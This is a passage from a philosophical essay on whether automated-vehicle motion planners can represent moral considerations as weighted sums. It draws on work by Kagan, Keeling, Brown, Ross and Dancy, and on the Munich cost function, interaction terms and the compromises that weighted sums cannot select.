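Whatever the driver does, the two results are on a par. But X offers the same prospects as Y, each slightly improved, so Hare thinks one should choose X. A planner that averages over the driver's behaviour before comparing totals will also choose X, because X has a lower average cost at every weight. A planner that compares the results separately for each thing the driver might do will not rank X above Y.

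Raz also thought that some values depend on people refusing to trade them. Someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month is likely to be indignant, and in his view a person who would put a price on companionship isn't capable of it. A cyclist might similarly object to a planner that weighs their injury against seconds of delay. But any vehicle that overtakes accepts some risk to save time, so its behaviour implies a weighting of injury against time, whether or not an engineer wrote one down. That weighting describes how the vehicle behaves, but it doesn't establish that the injury and the seconds are worth the same.

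### Whether the contributions add up

The philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each set out to kill a young cousin. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die.

Kagan (1988) attacks this way of arguing in *The additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Rachels's conclusion requires that a factor that matters will make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan claims that this requirement assumes that an act's moral status is a sum of separate contributions. If it is a sum, killing contributes the same amount everywhere, so one pair in which it contributes nothing would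 show that it never contributes anything. If factors combine in some other way, one pair shows very little about other cases. For example, it usually seems much worse to push someone into a pit than to let them fall in, but the difference seems to shrink or disappear if that person is trying to kill the one who pushes.

In traffic, fault matters when a vehicle has to divide a risk between people, but not when it can reduce the risk with a trivial delay. Suppose a vehicle can't avoid endangering one of two people, and one of them has just run a red light. Many people think it fairer for that person to bear the risk. But if a pedestrian is crossing on red and the vehicle can make them safer by braking gently, which delays its passenger by two seconds, few people would think the pedestrian deserves less braking because they broke a rule.

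A discount for fault misses this distinction. Suppose the planner halves the risk of anyone at fault and treats a two-second delay as equal to a risk of 0.0007. If braking causes that delay and lowers a pedestrian's risk by 0.001, the vehicle brakes for someone crossing on green but not for someone crossing on red, whose benefit counts as only 0.0005. An engineer who tested people's views with only the first pair would build in this mistake, and one who used only the second would conclude that fault never matters.

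Defenders of addition can say that such cases list the wrong factors. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, discusses this reply using an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which heat and rain each count against going for a run, but less so together, because rain makes the heat more bearable. Two vehicles meeting on a narrow road are a stricter case. They pass safely if both move to their left or both move to their right, and collide otherwise. Suppose each vehicle adds its weight, a or b, to a sum if it moves left and subtracts it if it moves right, and the sum must be negative when they collide and at no other time. The two ways of colliding give a − b and b − a, which can't both be negative because they add up to zero.

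The reply is that the collision matters, not either vehicle's move in itself, so the planner should first calculate the collision's probability and then give the collision a single term. This is a good answer for a planner, because the forecast and the harm model combine speeds, masses and positions in complicated ways before any moral term appears.

*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) takes this kind of redescription much further. Brown's example is a view he traces to Kant, that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when they are vicious. This view looks incompatible with adding values. The obvious rule for adding values, that the value of "X and Y" equals the value of X plus the value of Y, counts twice whatever X and Y have in common. "X and X" is the same as X, so the rule makes the value of X twice itself, which means everything has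 a value of zero.

Brown replaces it with a rule that avoids the overlap:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

Under this rule, the value of being virtuous and happy is the value of being virtuous plus the value of "not virtuous, or happy". This is compatible with the Kantian view, and Brown argues that addition defined this way places almost no limits on how people may rank complete situations. Addition becomes significant only where the parts can exist on their own. The rule makes addition defensible but gives an engineer little help, because a term for "not at fault, or the vehicle brakes" has no obvious meaning by itself, and the difficult part is still deciding what value to give each combination.

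Engineers need to know whether a sum of a particular list of terms can represent people's preferences. Decision analysis has a test for this called preferential independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). A group of considerations is preferentially independent of the rest if people's preference between two options that differ only in that group stays the same whatever the levels of the other considerations. An additive formula can represent the preferences if there are at least three considerations, every group passes this test, and some technical conditions hold. With only two considerations, a further condition is needed.

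Overtaking fails the test if the terms are the gap to the cyclist, the delay and the passing speed. Suppose one option leaves 1.5 metres and adds 5 seconds, and another leaves 1 metre and adds no delay. If the vehicle passes 50 km/h faster than the cyclist, most people would probably prefer the wider gap. At a difference of 10 km/h, they might prefer to save the time. No sum of separate terms for gap, delay and speed gives both results, because the speed term is the same for both options and cancels out. Replacing the gap and the speed with a single risk estimate may solve the problem.

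The Munich cost function adds up its principles, but one of them, equality, compares people's risks, so the total isn't a sum of separate contributions from each person. Suppose the Bayes and equality terms have equal weights, and the passenger's risk rises from 0.01 to 0.03. If the other two people each have a risk of 0.03, the cost falls from 0.037 to 0.030. If they each have a risk of 0.01, it rises from 0.010 to 0.030. The planner can't tell whether a change in the passenger's risk raises or lowers the cost without knowing everyone else's risk, which is what a concern for equality requires. The formula would therefore fail a test for separate personal contributions.

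Keeling's main argument is about rules for whether to act at all. Sometimes either of two factors is enough, as in a program that makes a new plan when a cyclist is uncomfortable or the driver is delayed. Sometimes both are necessary, such as a clear road and a wide gap before overtaking. In the model Keeling examines, each factor adds its weight if present and subtracts it if absent, and the act is right if the total is above zero. With two factors weighted a and b, this works where both are necessary but fails where either is enough, because a − b and b − a can't both be positive. If the act is also allowed at exactly zero, the model works where either is enough but fails where both are necessary.

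Keeling considers several repairs, including a constant added to the total and a value of zero for absent factors, and argues that none of them makes the model a correct account of how reasons work. An engineer can still use these two repairs. If absent factors count as zero and the total has to reach 1, either of two factors that weigh 1 each is enough alone, while two factors that weigh 0.6 each are enough only together. But any such formula would still fail in the case of the two vehicles on the narrow road.

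### Whether a weight stays the same

The British philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not harming them. He held that no fixed ranking settles every conflict between them. In one of his examples, a person who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose should break the promise if this would prevent a serious accident. But Ross denied that people should break a promise whenever that would do slightly more good. He thought people have to look at the whole situation and judge which duty is more pressing.

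A planner could still use weights under Ross's position, because each of his duties always counts in the same direction. It could have a term for each duty, with a weight that depends on how serious the promise or the harm is. Jonathan Dancy's position is harder to build into a planner, because he thinks the same fact can count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. For example, if something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if someone has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason for them to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, saving a passenger time usually counts in favour of overtaking, but it counts against overtaking if the passenger is fleeing after committing a robbery.

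A feature of an outcome can also be bad without making the outcome worse. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses Parfit's claim that inequality is a bad feature of an outcome but doesn't make it worse if it arises only because extra people exist. The Munich equality term can't make such exceptions. It treats the difference in risk between a cyclist and a pedestrian on a distant pavement like any other difference that size, although the pedestrian's safety doesn't add to the cyclist's risk.

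Surveys suggest that people's weights change with the situation. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros and colleagues separated mild and severe cases partly because earlier studies had found that people rated the importance of physical harm, psychological harm and legality differently in the two. Pilot participants also found it unrealistic for someone to die or be severely injured with little or no psychological harm, so the researchers used only moderate distress and severe trauma in the severe cases. This made the questions more believable, but the answers can't show how people weigh a severe injury that causes little distress.

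Engineers can allow for context by adding interaction terms, which multiply two features together:

J = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂

In the example about fault, x₁ could be 1 if a person broke a rule and x₂ could be 1 if protecting that person would endanger somebody else, with each 0 otherwise. If w₁ is zero, fault has no effect when the vehicle only has to slow down, and w₁₂ sets the effect of fault when the vehicle has to divide a risk between people. An interaction term also solves the problem of the two vehicles on the narrow road.

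Interaction terms need a lot of data. Noothigattu and colleagues had only about 14 answers per voter to estimate 23 weights. A term for every pair of features would add 253 weights per voter, and a separate value for every combination of 23 yes-or-no features would require about 8.4 million values. In the severe cases of the Dutch study, interactions between pairs of attributes would add 79 coefficients to estimate from only 12 questions.

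Interactions also make the formula harder to understand. If each consideration has one weight, a cyclists' organisation can object to a particular number. With 253 interactions, the effect of any weight depends on many others, and hardly anyone could say what the planner's priorities are. A formula with enough interactions can also fit any set of verdicts, including prejudiced ones, so a good fit is no reason to trust the verdicts. It seems better to add a few interactions that engineers can defend individually, such as a higher weight on progress for an ambulance on duty.

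If Dancy is right, no list of interactions is certain to be complete, because a new circumstance can always change a fact's moral significance. The more immediate problem is that a vehicle can't detect many of the circumstances that matter. If its sensors supply the same information about a passenger fleeing a robbery and one rushing to a hospital, any fixed formula will make the vehicle drive the same way for both, whereas a taxi driver might notice the difference.

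### Compromises that no weights select

Even with the right terms and weights, the option with the best total may not be the one the vehicle ought to take. Most people accept that a lower total risk is better, other things being equal. A planner that minimises the total relies on the much stronger claim that nothing else could ever change which option is right.

Weighted sums also rule out some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose three options give two people costs of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). If the first person's cost has a weight of w and the second's has a weight of 1 − w, the totals are 1 − w, w and 0.6. At least one of the first two totals is always 0.5 or less, so the third option, the compromise, can never have the lowest total, even though neither of the other options is better for both people.

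Other ways of combining the same costs can select it.

| Encoding | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, both weights 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| Weighted sum of squared costs, both weights 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Highest cost to either person | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Limit of 0.7 for each person | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | (0.6, 0.6) |
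| Lexical ordering, first person ranked first | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | (0, 1) |

With equal weights, any exponent above about 1.36 is enough to select the compromise, so it doesn't have to be 2. A plain lexical ordering can't select it, but a rulebook can if its rules measure only how far each cost exceeds 0.7.

The Munich cost function avoids the limit with its equality and maximin terms. With a Bayes weight of 1 and no maximin term, the planner selects the compromise at any equality weight above 0.1. But the same problem can recur when the planner adds the principles together. Suppose each of three trajectories scores 0 on one principle and 1 on the other two, where lower is better, while a fourth scores 0.7 on all three. The planner won't select the fourth under any set of weights, because one of the others always has a weighted average of two-thirds or less.

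CROSS shows a milder version of the problem. It isn't the best option for anybody, but BRAKE is worse for the cyclist and VERGE is worse for the passenger. A weighted sum of the three people's risks can select CROSS only if the oncoming driver's risk gets at most a ninth of the weight given to the passenger's. The equality principle and Leben's rule both select CROSS while giving the driver's risk full weight.

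Someone who prefers weighted sums can reply that such compromises should not be chosen. If the costs are chances of serious injury, a fair coin toss between (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives each person a 50 per cent chance, compared with 60 per cent under the compromise, so both have reason to prefer the coin toss. This is a good reply if the vehicle would actually toss a coin. But if w is fixed slightly above 0.5, the planner always chooses (0, 1), and the second person is certain to be seriously injured. The reply is also weaker when the two costs are danger and delay, because a coin toss between an intolerably dangerous manoeuvre and an intolerably slow one always selects an intolerable manoeuvre.

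The limit disappears in convex problems, where options can be mixed and a mixture's penalty is no higher than the average of its parts' penalties. Emergencies often aren't convex. For example, a vehicle may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the path halfway between would hit it.

### Judgement and explicit numbers

Minimising a cost also leaves out the difference between what a driver must do and what is merely good to do. A driver who stops to let a group of cyclists cross may be doing more than duty requires, since driving on safely and lawfully would not be wrong. Keeling mentions acts beyond duty among the things the additive model can't represent. A planner could treat every option below some cost as acceptable, following the view that people may sometimes choose what is good enough, but it would then need another rule to pick one of them.

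A broader objection is that people use moral judgement to notice what matters as well as to weigh it. Suppose someone is lying injured beside an empty road. A decent driver would stop to help, even if it made them late. A planner without a term for rescue would treat the person as an obstacle, give them plenty of room, and drive on, and it would still score very highly. Engineers could add a term for this case once somebody had thought of it, but a driver can respond to it without having thought of it beforehand.

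In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues accept a strong version of this objection but still defend a calculated rule. They hold that nobody can compute dignity or reduce the context of a moral decision to numbers, and that a machine doesn't understand what its numbers stand for. They conclude that an automated vehicle makes no ethical decisions, although its actions can still be discriminatory or harmful.

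Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that is programmed to decide whom to serve, and that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion about either group, yet people have good reason to object to the pattern. They conclude that designers must constrain such machines to do as little harm as possible. The designers therefore make the moral judgement, and the vehicle only carries out the resulting calculation.

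This division of work is sensible, but if numbers can't capture the context, a rule made of numbers will sometimes give the wrong result, however wisely its designers chose it. People would still have to use their judgement after the vehicle is on the road, reviewing what it did and changing the rule.

The main argument for explicit numbers is that people can check and criticise them. A planner with fixed weights treats identical inputs identically, apart from any deliberate randomness, while two drivers, or one driver on different days, may not. Researchers can change one person's risk and rerun the decision. Critics can also find mistakes much more easily than they could in a driver's instincts. Geisslinger and colleagues published their responsibility term, so a reader can work out that it could reward extra risk to a person at fault, and Geisslinger later corrected its scale.

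Writing the numbers down can also reveal priorities that people didn't know they had. Gros and colleagues prefer observing choices to asking for ratings because people often struggle to state their preferences accurately. A driver who always squeezes past cyclists may never have thought about how much danger they accept to save a few seconds, and might be embarrassed to see it as a number.

Research on prediction gives some support to fixed formulas. The psychologist Paul Meehl found in 1954 that simple statistical rules usually predicted outcomes such as success in training at least as well as experts did. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a sum with equal weights could often predict better than an expert, largely because people apply their own standards inconsistently. But these researchers could compare each prediction with what later happened. Nobody can check in the same way whether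 a cyclist's risk should have counted twice or three times, so applying a weight consistently helps only if the weight is reasonable. If it isn't, every vehicle in the fleet repeats the same mistake, and critics can't easily trace the mistake to the weight unless the manufacturer has published it.
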